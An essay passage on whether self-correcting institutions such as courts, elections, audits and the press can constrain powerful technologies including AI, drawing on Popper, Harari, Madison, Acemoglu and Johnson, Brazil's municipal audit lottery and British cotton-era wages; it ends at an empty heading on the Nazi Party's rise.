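# Can Self-Correcting Institutions Constrain Powerful Technologies? The Historical Record and What It Implies for AI

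## What a self-correcting institution is, and what it must constrain

A self-correcting institution is one with a working procedure for finding, admitting and repairing errors, including its own. In a court system, for example, a higher court can overturn a lower court's verdict and can later overrule its own decisions. Science has retractions and repeat experiments, and democracies have elections, which let voters remove a government that has done badly. Much of the optimism about governing artificial intelligence (AI) rests on such institutions. Optimists reason that courts, a free press, elections and science have found and fixed grave errors before, so they can probably cope with AI and with the companies and states that control it. Sceptics answer that past corrections often came late, or needed conditions that AI may remove.

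The philosopher Karl Popper and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both put error-correction at the centre of their politics. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* recounts that Harari contrasts self-correcting systems with totalitarian ones. The idea also comes partly from engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), looked for comparable self-regulation in modern societies and found remarkably little. Birnbaum, in *The cybernetic institution*, was more hopeful about colleges and universities, which he described as self-correcting institutions with "sensing mechanisms" that detect departures from an acceptable level and feedback loops that respond. The comparison with a thermostat is limited, however, because people in institutions often gain by hiding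 errors.

### The four steps

Correction takes four steps. Someone must detect the error, and someone must be able to report it without losing a job or worse. A body with authority must then decide what to do, and someone must enforce the decision, even against resistance.

In an invented town, the publicly owned water utility switches to a cheaper treatment chemical that corrodes old pipes, and lead gets into the water. The utility's manager sees the test results and leaves the worst samples out of the published figures. If the loop works, a laboratory technician compares the raw results with the published ones and notices the missing samples. She takes both sets to the county health inspector, and the law forbids the utility to fire her for it. The county health board hears both sides and orders the utility to go back to the old chemical. The utility stalls, so a court fines it and puts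 an outsider in charge of the plant until the water is clean.

If any one step fails, the town keeps drinking lead. The utility might sample only new houses, which have no lead pipes, so nobody detects the problem and the inspector, the board and the court have no reason to act. The technician might find lead but withhold the results because her manager dismissed a colleague last year over a critical memo. She might report them to an inspector who has only advisory powers, while the health board and the town council each insist that the other is responsible for the pipes. Or the board could issue its order, but no one has the power to fine the utility when it misses the deadline.

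If, for illustration, each of the four steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole loop would finish only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Adding a second, independent route at each step, so that a step fails only when both routes do, would raise the figure to about 96 in 100 (0.99⁴). The case for such duplication is an old one in public administration. *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) describes a chief petty officer on a nuclear-powered vessel who resented having his work checked. His supervisor replied that the chance of two or more attentive people making the same mistake at the same time approaches zero. This benefit depends on the routes being independent. If the mayor appoints both the utility's manager and the health board, the town has fewer independent routes than it seems to.

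The definition also covers an institution's own errors. The town's health board made one when it approved the utility's sampling plan. If the board punishes the utility but says nothing about the plan, it hasn't corrected its own error.

Scholars of public accountability use similar sequences. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* sets out much the same stages. Both start with the actor's own account, which is a weak starting point when the actor is hiding something, so safe reporting needs a separate step.

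Landau and Chisholm give the best examples of that step. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for its booster rockets, had spotted the danger in the O-ring seals and demanded a postponement. Their warning never reached the official who made the final decision to launch. The engineers were demoted for speaking up, and got their positions back only after the commission investigating the accident reacted sharply. On the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, by contrast, a seaman admitted that he had lost a wrench on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The officer in charge diverted airborne planes to bases on land and sent hundreds of people to search. They found the wrench, and the next day the ship held a ceremony to commend the seaman. These stories were picked to make a point and don't show how often organisations behave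 either way, but they do show that an organisation can choose how it treats people who bring bad news.

### Where checks sit

A check is any person, body or rule able to stop, expose or reverse a use of power. Some checks are internal, such as auditors, safety offices and appeals to a more senior official. They are close to the facts, but they usually share a boss with the people they check. According to Landau and Chisholm, a special top-level unit outside NASA's normal chain of command reviewed every critical decision during the Apollo programme, including the decision to launch. For the shuttle, managers under pressure to hold down costs cut back testing and backup systems. Internal checks can also work without a single overseer. *Control as an Organizational Process*, a study of one industrial plant, found that several decentralised control loops handled safety adequately, in an area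 where managers could not forecast the results of their decisions with any accuracy. The evidence comes from only one plant, but it shows that decentralised checks can work.

Other checks operate between the branches of a state, mainly through courts and legislatures, but also through audit offices and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against public bodies). O'Donnell's *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (1998) asks why such bodies so often fail in countries that hold fair elections. He argues that they need legal powers and must be willing and able to use them. Even then they rarely succeed alone, because major cases depend on courts or on a legislature prepared to impeach. Bovens makes a similar point about ombudsmen and auditors, who can expose mismanagement but usually rely on parliament to put pressure on a minister. The inspector in the invented town relies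 on the board in the same way, and the board in turn relies on the court.

The press, civil society groups, voters and competitors act as checks from outside. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) distinguishes two jobs a check may do: making the powerful answer for their conduct, and rewarding or punishing them for it. Journalists can do the first but cannot impose penalties. Voters mainly do the second, and O'Donnell adds that they can do it only periodically. Competitors discipline a firm when its customers can see what is wrong and go elsewhere, which nobody on the town's water mains can do. Wiener doubted that competition corrects much even where rivals exist. He argued from game theory that when there are many players, coalitions form and betray one another, and no stable balance results. He offered no measurements, so his argument is a reason for caution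 about markets, not an empirical finding.

Where courts are weak, the press and elections tend to be weak too, so these checks are likely to fail as backups for one another just where people need them. Lührmann and colleagues used expert ratings to score 177 countries and territories between 1900 and 2016 on constraint by voters, by state bodies, and by the media and civil society. The first two scores correlated at 0.72, and the third correlated with each of them at above 0.8. The exceptions include Iran, which in 2016 scored relatively high on oversight by state bodies but low overall, and Bangladesh, which had weak state oversight but a civil society strong enough to bring it close to the world average for outside scrutiny.

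The checks also develop at different times. V-Dem's *Political Accountability*, a brief from the research project that collects those ratings, reports that high levels of electoral accountability generally appear before high levels of the other kinds. South Africa's scores began to rise in a different order, with state bodies first from 1984, then media and civil society from 1990, and elections after 1994.

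A check can also push an institution in the wrong direction. Landau and Chisholm note that the day after Challenger broke up, the US General Accounting Office cancelled an investigation into why NASA was not launching shuttles fast enough.

### Power over information

The manager of the water utility has power over valves and chemicals, and also over test results. Power over test results is information-based power, which comes from controlling what is recorded, known, published or believed.

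A nuclear reactor gives its operator mostly physical power, such as the ability to light a city or contaminate the surrounding land. Owning one does not change what judges read or newspapers print. Neighbours can measure radiation from outside the fence, and inspectors know where the building is and can shut it. Information-based power is harder to deal with because it can interfere with each of the four steps. Whoever keeps the records can prevent detection, and whoever runs the channels can suppress a report or find out who sent it. Anyone who controls what a board believes will shape its decision, and an enforcement order does little if the people who should act on it never hear of it.

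*Change of state* (Thiollent, 2007), a review of a book by the information-policy scholar Sandra Braman, describes her distinction between four kinds of power. Instrumental power works on the material world through physical force, structural power works through rules and institutions, and symbolic power works through ideas, words and images. Informational power manipulates the informational bases of the other three. Braman's abstract for *Information, Policy, and Power in the Informational State* (2007) likewise describes informational power as altering the means by which the others operate.

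The political economist Susan Strange reached a similar view by different reasoning. She named four sources of the power to set the terms on which others must act: control over security, production, credit, and "knowledge, beliefs and ideas" (quoted in Gwynn, *Susan Strange*). Haggart and Germain (2025), in *Strangely inspired*, consider knowledge the most consequential of the four today and say it runs through the others, though they concede that Strange developed it least. They also stress her view that such power never belonged to states alone. These classifications help in deciding where to look for power, but they do not prove that whoever controls information can escape every check.

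Wiener came closer to giving an argument for that conclusion. He thought small, close-knit communities regulate themselves fairly well because people who take advantage of their neighbours have to go on living among them. In large societies, he argued, the powerful can protect themselves with wealth, privacy, libel law and ownership of the means of communication. He considered control of communication the most important force working against self-regulation. He also distrusted hopeful schemes for reform, comparing their supporters to mice who agree that someone should bell the cat. He was writing about newspapers, radio and film at a time when reaching a large audience was expensive. Cheaper publishing might weaken his case.

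The two kinds of power overlap. Reactor operators can falsify their logs, and a censor needs police. AI involves both kinds because the systems run on chips in buildings that an inspector could visit, and their output is largely information.

### Three questions and a standard

People who argue about optimism tend to conflate three questions: whether institutions correct errors at all, whether they do so in time, and whether they can correct the powerful.

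Correction lag is the time from the first harm or credible warning to an enforced remedy. Suppose the town's utility changes its chemical in January. The technician spots the gap in September and reports it in November, the board rules the following June, and the court forces the utility to change back the January after that. The lag is two years, including eight months before anyone detects the problem. Whether two years is quick enough depends on the damage. The town can still replace its pipes, but it cannot undo the harm lead has done to a small child's brain. This makes the mistake an irreversible error, one whose damage nobody can repair after noticing it. Correction comes in time only if the lag is shorter than the period in which the damage can still be repaired. Some checks can be used only at fixed times, which limits how short the lag can be. With elections every four years, voters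 may have to wait nearly that long to act.

An institution that regularly corrects ordinary people may still be unable to correct powerful ones. An inspectorate can build an excellent record by disciplining plumbers and technicians every month without ever acting against the mayor. O'Donnell observed that leaders who regard an election victory as a licence to govern as they see fit tend at first to ignore the agencies meant to control them, and over the longer run prefer to abolish, co-opt or neutralise them. A record of routine corrections is therefore weak evidence of how an institution would fare against someone able to disable it.

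Bovens proposes judging an arrangement by whether it helps elected bodies control the executive, curbs abuse of power, and helps officials learn. He warns that an arrangement can do well on one criterion and badly on another, since strict controls against corruption may leave an agency too rule-bound to improve. None of the three criteria measures speed, which may matter most for a fast-moving technology.

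| Question | Counts for optimism | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does correction happen at all? | Someone exposed the error, and an enforced remedy followed | People knew of the error, and no enforced remedy followed |
| Does it come in time? | The remedy arrived while most of the damage was still repairable | The remedy arrived after grave damage had become permanent |
| Does it reach the powerful? | The remedy bound those who held the technology or controlled the information, despite their resistance | Only subordinates paid, or the powerful disabled the check |

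A case can get a yes on one line and a no on the next, and strong optimism requires a yes on all three. Exposure alone does not count as a yes on any line. Bovens argues that transparency does not amount to accountability, because publishing a fact does not oblige anyone to judge it. A law that officials ignore does not count either. The remedy must also have come through a check. If a firm drops a harmful product because people stopped buying it, or a regime's censorship ends because the regime lost a war, the case does not count as self-correction.

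The historical record omits errors that nobody detected, which makes institutions look better than they were. It also omits abuses that officials never attempted because they feared an audit or a trial, which makes institutions look worse; Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions matters even when nobody imposes any. We have no good way to tell which omission has the larger effect, so historical cases are better evidence of how correction succeeds or fails than of how often it succeeds.

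## The case that error-correcting institutions keep power in check

Optimists still rely on the central argument of Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper worked on the book in New Zealand while fascism was spreading through Europe and his native Austria, and he called it part of his "war effort". Philosophers since Plato had asked who should rule, and had proposed the wise, the people or the workers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper instead asked how a society can arrange its institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

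People who focus on picking the right ruler have no plan for when they pick the wrong one, which Popper assumed would eventually happen. In *On the Theory of Democracy*, Popper (1987) divided states into those whose people can remove a government without bloodshed and those whose people cannot. A government that voters can dismiss has a strong incentive to keep them content, and it loses that incentive once it feels safe. Voters don't need to be wise for this to work. Popper rejected the idea that the majority is always right, and asked citizens only to remove leaders who have done badly.

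Popper did not think elections were enough. Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010) quotes his example of a majority under six feet tall who vote that the minority over six feet shall pay all the taxes. He therefore wanted other bodies to limit rulers' power, however many votes they win. He gave little thought to how those bodies should work, but he had firm views on voting systems. Voters can correct a mistake only if they can tell who made it, and Popper preferred two large parties because voters then know whom to blame. A badly beaten party also has to examine its own mistakes. Under proportional representation, coalition partners share the blame, and a party that loses its majority can often stay in office with a small ally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that American voters face a similar difficulty, since one party seldom controls the presidency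 and both houses of Congress.

Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* points to a gap in Popper's definition of democracy. The definition offers no help when voters replace a government that believes in democracy with one that does not. That peaceful change of government may be the last.

### Small, reversible reforms

Popper applied the same reasoning to policy. In what he called piecemeal social engineering, officials change one institution at a time to deal with a concrete problem such as unemployment or disease, then watch the results and adjust. Every reform has effects that nobody foresaw. A government that has changed one institution has a fair chance of tracing a bad result to its cause, but one that rebuilds ten at once cannot tell which change did the harm and will find the old arrangements harder to restore. Popper also wanted reformers to reduce suffering instead of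 pursuing an ideal of happiness, partly because people agree more easily on what counts as suffering than on what counts as happiness.

He contrasted this with utopian planning, which tries to remake a whole society from a blueprint. This takes enormous power, and planners who have it tend to silence critics, so they stop hearing about the damage their plans do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Soviet collectivisation of farming as an example. Harvests fell steeply, and some 10 million people died from mass starvation and the leadership's murder of peasants who resisted.

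While writing the book, however, Popper himself regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. He still thought of the Russian revolution as progressive, and the outside world did not yet know the worst. His mistake is a problem for the theory, because if he could misjudge a case this large, other people will also find it hard to tell, at the time and from outside, whether a reform is small enough to undo. It is hardest when the reformers control the news about the results, as the Soviet government did.

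### Why more information is not enough

Popper's theory depends on critics and voters who can find out what went wrong. In *Nexus* (2024), Harari asks why they so often fail. He begins by attacking what he calls the naive view of information, that more information leads to truth, and truth to power and wisdom. On this view, if doctors conspired to hide the cause of an epidemic, the free circulation of medical data would eventually expose them. Harari sees the same belief in Ronald Reagan's 1989 prediction that the microchip would bring down totalitarian control, and in Google's aim of making the world's information universally accessible.

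Harari grants that the naive view is sometimes right. The poet Goethe's parents and Goethe himself had twelve children between them, and only three reached adulthood. By 2020 more than 95 per cent of children worldwide lived past their fifteenth birthday, which Harari says would have been impossible if people had not collected and shared medical data on a huge scale.

Harari thinks medicine is not typical, because finding the truth usually takes more work than inventing fiction. He told the magazine editor Nathan Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that a historian of Rome may spend ten years learning Latin, Greek and how to read inscriptions, and must then work out whether an inscription by the emperor Augustus is propaganda. Someone who makes up a story about Rome can skip all of this. The truth also tends to be complicated and often painful, while an author can make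 fiction as simple and flattering as the audience likes. Harari concludes that truth is bound to lose if people merely flood the world with information, and he gives the European witch hunts as one example.

"Bound to lose" is too strong. An engineer who believes something false about steel will find out when the bridge sags, and doctors who use a bad treatment can count the deaths. Harari's argument works best where a false belief does little harm to the person who holds it. This is often the case in politics, because one voter's mistake almost never decides who governs.

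Falsehoods also survive because they are useful. Harari argues that strangers cooperate in large numbers only when they share a story, such as a religion or a national myth. A state that wants an atomic bomb needs correct physics, but it also needs miners, builders and farmers who support the project, and an ideology can motivate them whether or not it is true. He says the people who know how to keep order usually direct the people who know the facts. Wink (2025), in notes on the book, quotes Harari's view that information networks have always had to balance truth against order, and that sacrificing either has drawbacks. Leaders who put order first have a reason to hide errors, because admitting them may weaken the story that holds their followers together.

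*Nexus* gives the small example of Cher Ami, a pigeon famous for saving a trapped American battalion in the First World War by carrying its position to headquarters. The historian Frank Blazich showed in 2021 that headquarters had learned the position about twenty minutes before the bird arrived. He also found no proof that the bird was Cher Ami. The legend suited the army, which wanted publicity for its pigeon service, and even survivors of the battalion came to accept it. The correction took about a century, but the delay did little harm because the stakes were low.

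### Institutions that expose their own errors

Harari's remedy is for societies to pay for institutions that do the expensive work of finding and explaining the truth, such as universities, newspapers and courts. These institutions also have to look for their own mistakes. In a video talk for the website Big Think, Harari stresses that good institutions can do this without relying on anything outside them, and science is one of his leading examples. Their need for funding creates a weakness, because whoever funds a court or a newspaper can threaten to stop.

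Harari, like Popper, thinks elections alone are not enough to keep power in check. He describes a dictatorship as an information network in which everything flows to one centre, and a democracy as one in which many people decide things without asking the capital. Soviet planners received more information than they could process, and nobody could correct the bad economic decisions that followed. Harari takes seriously the idea that AI could make such central control efficient, but argues that the AI would still make mistakes, some of them terrible, and that a centralised system would have no way to correct them.

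A democracy turns into a dictatorship when an elected government takes over the other checks on its power. Once it controls the courts and the media, it can keep holding elections and win each with 90 per cent of the vote. Harari told Gardels that this has happened in Russia and Venezuela. Such takeovers can start with the attacks on oversight agencies that O'Donnell described. On this account, the checks protect one another, so losing any one endangers the rest.

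The same reasoning makes Harari sceptical of detailed rules written in advance. He argues that nobody can predict how AI will develop over the next few decades, so legislators will probably guard against the wrong things. He prefers what he calls "living institutions", with talented staff and the best technology, that can spot dangers and respond as they arise. He does not trust the letter of the law alone, or a charismatic genius, to do this. Like Popper, who favoured piecemeal reform, Harari expects mistakes and wants someone in place to notice them.

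A living institution has two disadvantages compared with a fixed rule. Its staff have more discretion, so a company or a minister has more to gain by winning them over. They also respond to dangers that have already appeared, which is too late if the first serious mistake is irreversible. Harari does accept some advance rules, and in the same talk he calls for a ban on bots that pretend to be human.

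### What happened when Brazil added a check

Popper argued mostly in the abstract, and Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024) says that Harari sometimes cherry-picks his examples. Stronger evidence comes from comparing places where a check was added with similar places without one.

The best of these comparisons comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It invited journalists and political parties to watch the draw. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each place, checking the accounts, inspecting building works and listening to residents' complaints. The government sent their reports to prosecutors and the local legislature, and released summaries online and to the media.

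The auditors found, for example, that the municipality of São Francisco do Conde, in the state of Bahia, had hired a firm without competitive bidding to build about nine kilometres of road. Based on similar roads, the work should have cost about 1 million reais, but the municipality paid 5 million. The firm had no construction experience, so it paid another company 1.8 million to do the work. It also gave the mayor's family an apartment worth 600,000 reais.

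Brazil held municipal elections in October 2004, after some of the audits and before others. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan used this timing to study 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for a second term. Voters in 205 of them could learn the audit results before the election, and the other 168 were audited afterwards. Because a lottery had set the order, the two groups were alike in almost every respect the researchers could measure. Ferraz and Finan counted reported cases of procurement fraud, diverted funds and inflated invoices in each municipality, and compared mayors with similar counts.

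On average, the audits had little effect on re-election. Mayors audited before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to be re-elected, a difference that could easily be chance (the standard error was 5.3 points). But this average combines two opposite effects, since a clean report might help a mayor and a bad one might hurt. Among mayors audited too late for voters to know the findings, about 40 per cent won re-election, almost regardless of how corrupt they were. Among those audited in time, about 53 per cent of mayors with no violations won, compared with about 20 per cent of those with three.

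In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, the change in a mayor's chance of re-election, in percentage points, was roughly 6.8 − 7.0 × (number of violations). One violation therefore made almost no difference, while two lowered the chance by about 7 points and three by about 14. Ferraz and Finan infer that voters already expected some corruption and punished only mayors who were more corrupt than expected.

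Local radio strengthened the effect. In municipalities with one station, two reported violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, and a clean report raised it by 17. Radio stations were not assigned by lottery, though, so places with radio may have differed in other ways. The results were much the same after adjusting for differences such as education, urbanisation and political competition.

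The main estimate is less secure than the use of a lottery suggests. It leaves out eleven municipalities with more than five violations, and even then it is statistically significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. When the same straight-line model includes those municipalities, the effect per violation falls to 3.8 points and is no longer significant. A curved model that keeps all 373 municipalities again finds a large effect, nearly 18 points at three violations. The evidence supports the claim that publicity about serious corruption lost mayors votes, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

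The Brazilian case also meets some parts of the previous section's standard better than others. Voters did impose a penalty, but it came roughly one to four years after the spending, since the auditors examined transfers from 2001 to 2003. Losing an election also did not return the money. Mayors with more political power, or with allies higher up in government, did not get gentler audits. But the programme covered only municipalities with fewer than 450,000 inhabitants, and the auditors worked for a federal government much stronger than any mayor they investigated.

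### Whether checks change what officials do

Removing a corrupt mayor may not reduce corruption, because the next mayor may steal as much. The studies that Ferraz and Finan summarise come closer to measuring conduct. Reinikka and Svensson (2005) found that an information campaign in Uganda, aimed at officials who were diverting school money, raised the share of their entitlement that schools received by 13 per cent. Olken (2007) ran a randomised experiment on infrastructure projects in 608 Indonesian villages and found that central audits controlled corruption better than encouraging villagers to monitor the work themselves. This suggests that professional checks restrain people in power better than relying on the public to watch them unaided.

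Besley and Burgess (2002) compared how Indian state governments responded over time when food production fell or floods damaged the harvest. Governments distributed more public food and spent more on disaster relief in response to these shocks where newspaper circulation was higher and elections held politicians more firmly to account. Because the comparison is of responses to shocks, a state that was equally generous every year would not produce this result. However, newspaper circulation was not randomly assigned, and states with more readers may also have had more capable officials.

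In the United States, an informed public also got more out of its government. Strömberg (1999) found that counties with more radio listeners received more relief money under the New Deal, the federal programme against the Depression of the 1930s. But a new medium can also weaken a check on power. Gentzkow (2006) found that when television arrived, people read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio. They knew less about politics, and fewer of them voted.

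These studies support the optimists. Officials in several very different countries behaved better, or faced consequences for behaving badly, when someone independent gathered the facts and a wide public heard them. But all the studies concern money, which auditors know how to trace, or disasters, which anyone can see, and none involves a technology that the officials did not understand.

### Two objections

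One objection to Harari is that his advice amounts to carrying on with liberal democracy. This is partly true, since courts, elections and a free press are not new ideas, and Australian Book Review notes that he does not discuss new proposals for AI guardrails. Philosophy Now also calls his hope for global cooperation vague.

In the Brazilian study, voters before 2003 were re-electing very corrupt mayors about as often as honest ones, even though the country already had elections, a press and courts. The audits added one missing part by getting reliable information to voters in time. A country can be a liberal democracy without having an audit lottery, so the advice to strengthen self-correction does ask for changes. Neither Popper nor Harari says much about which changes to make first. For AI, somebody would still have to decide what inspectors should examine, who should pay them, and what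 they could order a company to do.

The second objection is that the theory assumes institutions that already work. Philosophics' *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4* agrees that self-correction is valuable but argues that Harari defends self-correcting institutions too strongly. Brazil's audit lottery relied on auditors who had won their posts in competitive examinations and earned good salaries. A country with a corrupt civil service could copy the lottery and still get worthless reports.

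But a reform does not need every institution to be sound. The Brazilian programme worked around dishonest mayors, and the Ugandan campaign helped schools even though officials had been diverting their money. One honest body can improve another, which is how piecemeal reform is supposed to spread. V-Dem's finding that elections usually become effective before other checks also suggests that countries have built their checks gradually, starting from an incomplete set.

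The answer fails when no independent body is left to start from. Harari himself says that voters cannot rescue a country whose government controls the courts and the media. He also asks what can compel a leader to hand back power, and calls this the big problem of democracy since ancient Greece. His reply is to keep power distributed, which is good advice for a country that still has several centres of power. But it does not explain who can force a government or a company to accept a check that it is strong enough to refuse. Brazil's mayors had to open their books because the federal government sent the auditors and the money. No lottery could have sent auditors into the presidential palace unless the president had agreed or someone had been able to force the president to accept them.

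## The case that checks come from rival power

Brazil's mayors accepted the auditors because the federal government was stronger than they were. Some theorists think every check on the powerful works this way. In their view, a court or an inspectorate can restrain powerful people only when organised groups, such as unions, parties, firms or other states, are strong enough to make them obey.

The classic statement is James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Madison doubted that a written division of powers would keep each branch within its limits. He wanted the people in each branch to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who enjoys power will defend the Senate against a president, whether or not the senator cares about liberty.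 For the same reason, Madison wanted each branch to have as little say as possible over the appointments and pay of the others. He made an exception for appointing judges, because they need special qualifications, and he trusted that permanent tenure would soon end any loyalty to whoever appointed them.

Madison also wanted divisions outside the government. Like Popper, he worried about a majority oppressing a minority. He argued that a large country contains so many interests and religious sects that a majority can seldom unite around an unjust aim.

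Madison's argument is weakest where it relies on ambition to make officials check one another. If a senator's career depends on the president's party, ambition gives the senator a reason to help the president. Madison thought rival interests were useful in private affairs too, but Federalist No. 51 contains no design for restraining a powerful company.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson extended the argument to society as a whole in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). A state much stronger than its society becomes despotic, while a weak state cannot protect people from one another. Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026) describes the corridor between these dangers as the place where states and societies contend and liberty survives. Both sides must keep gaining strength to stay in it. Acemoglu and Robinson call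 this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay where she is. This implies that a government with a powerful new technology becomes more dangerous unless the people outside it also become stronger.

### Who gained from the cotton machines

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply this reasoning to technology in *Power and Progress* (2023). They dispute the belief, which they call the productivity bandwagon, that higher productivity eventually raises everyone's wages. Their main historical example is the British cotton industry, and *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) gives the figures.

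Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Cheap yarn at first created more work for handloom weavers, who made cloth at home and by some accounts earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. But their average weekly wage then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and its buying power more than halved. Factories, which were adopting power looms, paid about 120 pence throughout. Cotton was one of the most innovative industries in the world, yet the average wage for weavers and factory workers together fell from 200 pence to 108.

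The average wage can stay flat while output per worker rises, because it equals output per worker multiplied by the share of output that goes to workers. If output per worker doubles while the workers' share falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the wage does not change. The share tends to fall when machines take over existing tasks and to rise when there are new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that bargaining power also matters.

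The weavers had very little power. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832. For much of the period the law barred workers from bargaining collectively, while factory owners agreed not to hire people who had quit another local mill. In August 1819 the authorities used force to break up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people calling for political reform in Manchester.

Parliament ordered no remedy for the weavers' wages, even though people had detected the problem and reported it. The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he publicly changed his mind in 1821. In 1835 a parliamentary committee published evidence on how much food a weaver's weekly income could buy. The average across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

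Acemoglu and Johnson think workers began to share widely in the gains only after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry created new jobs in repair, design and clerical work. Workers also gained the means to demand more. Parliament gave many urban working men the vote in 1867 and gave unions stronger legal protection in 1871. Factories could no longer employ very young children or impose such long hours.

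### The dispute over wages

Historians agree that handloom weavers' pay collapsed, but they disagree about wages in the economy as a whole. Lindert and Williamson estimated in 1983 that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In reply, Feinstein estimated in 1998 that they rose only 12 per cent from 1780 to 1840. From 1815 to 1851, real wages rose 21 per cent in Feinstein's series, 25 per cent in Allen's and 51 per cent in Clark's.

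These three use very similar figures for money wages, so the gap comes almost entirely from prices. In Clark's first index, bread and flour made up 18.5 per cent of a working family's budget, compared with roughly 30 per cent in Feinstein's. Clark's figure was low partly because it drew on a political pamphlet from 1734. Clark later raised it, but the argument over bread prices continues. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index.

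The choice of series matters less than it first seems, because all three show stagnation before 1815 and even Clark's figure is little more than 1 per cent a year. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda use farm wages and estimate the whole rise between 1770 and 1833 at 8 or 13 per cent, depending on the price index.

The cause of the stagnation is harder to establish. War with France pushed up grain prices, the weather was bad, and the population grew at an unprecedented rate. Weaving was also easy to learn, and thousands of people had crowded into it. Piece rates for muslin were already falling soon after 1800, and power looms cannot explain the early part of that fall, because Britain had only about 2,400 of them as late as 1813.

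The timing of the recovery also fits poorly with the rival-power account. Historians broadly agree that real wages across the economy grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s, some thirty years before the reform of 1867. Votes for working men cannot have started that rise, although votes and unions may have helped to sustain it and to improve conditions in factories. The British record is strong evidence that workers can wait decades for a share of the gains from a new technology, but weaker evidence that organised workers ended the wait.

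### The same argument applied to AI

Acemoglu and Johnson see AI as another technology whose effects depend on choices. Knowable Magazine reported in 2025 that they wanted governments to spread the benefits through new policies and retraining. In February 2026 they developed the idea with the labour economist David Autor in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, which defines a technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

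Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for repairing aircraft. One gives instructions so detailed that "any kid with a screwdriver" can follow them. Another suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who still has to judge what is wrong. Either might save an airline money, but the first makes the mechanic's training worthless, while the second makes it more useful. They expect companies to invest too little in the second kind, because automation looks more profitable and because much of the AI field treats machines that surpass all human abilities as its highest goal.

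The economist Joshua Gans wrote that even after reading the paper he did not know what pro-worker AI was. The definition is hard to apply, since a tool that makes each mechanic more capable may also let the airline employ fewer mechanics. The paper's optimism also rests partly on AI being too unreliable to do many jobs alone, and that could change quickly.

The paper considers nine policy directions, including tax reform, stronger competition and more say for workers. A deeper difficulty is that most of them need a government that already wants to act, whereas *Power and Progress* argues that governments share the gains when organised people press them to. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson help to direct, says workers will need political and bargaining power even if AI creates new tasks for them.

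It is not clear who would organise them. Acemoglu said on Conversations with Tyler in July 2026 that the industrial working class behind the old unions no longer exists. He now counts anyone who lives mainly on wages as working class, and he agreed that this includes MIT professors, if only as a borderline case. A group that broad has many votes, but its members may want very different things, and AI may weaken their threat to strike.

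### Dispersed ownership instead of state control

Market liberals also want power to check power, but they fear the state's power most. In 2023 Harari called for an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. The economist Pierre Lemieux replied on Econlib that a state that controlled AI would be more likely to use it against disobedient citizens than to protect them. He thought the risk would be much lower if individuals, companies and decentralised governments could all use AI freely.

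The history of nuclear secrecy gives this fear some support. After the Second World War, US law made whole categories of nuclear research secret from the start and gave the government a monopoly over the material for bombs and reactors. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how members of the Federation of Atomic Scientists lobbied for civilian control, and how the FBI and a congressional committee smeared several of them as communist sympathisers. Officials often cited national security to withhold relevant evidence from the accused members' lawyers. A state that controlled AI could hide its mistakes behind similar rules.

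Cotton is a harder case for market liberals. The industry had many owners in strong competition, but they still agreed not to hire one another's workers. Many handloom weavers were more like small businesspeople than employees, since they worked at home on cheap equipment and sold cloth rather than labour. Dispersed ownership did not help them once factories had much better equipment. Sharing AI widely would similarly do little to spread power if most people could use only a far weaker version than the one a few companies kept.

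A market liberal can answer that workers do not need rival power because growth will benefit them anyway. Tyler Cowen, the economist who interviewed Acemoglu, said that American wages are high and that labour's share of income has fallen only from 62 to 60 per cent, counting pay in company shares. Acemoglu replied that much of the growth in post-war wages came from new tasks, and that wages fell for the manual workers whose jobs robots took over. Both can be right, since a national average can hold steady while some groups lose badly. Cowen's figures still weaken any claim that automation without strong unions must impoverish workers in general.

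### Clubs and the rise of the Nazi Party

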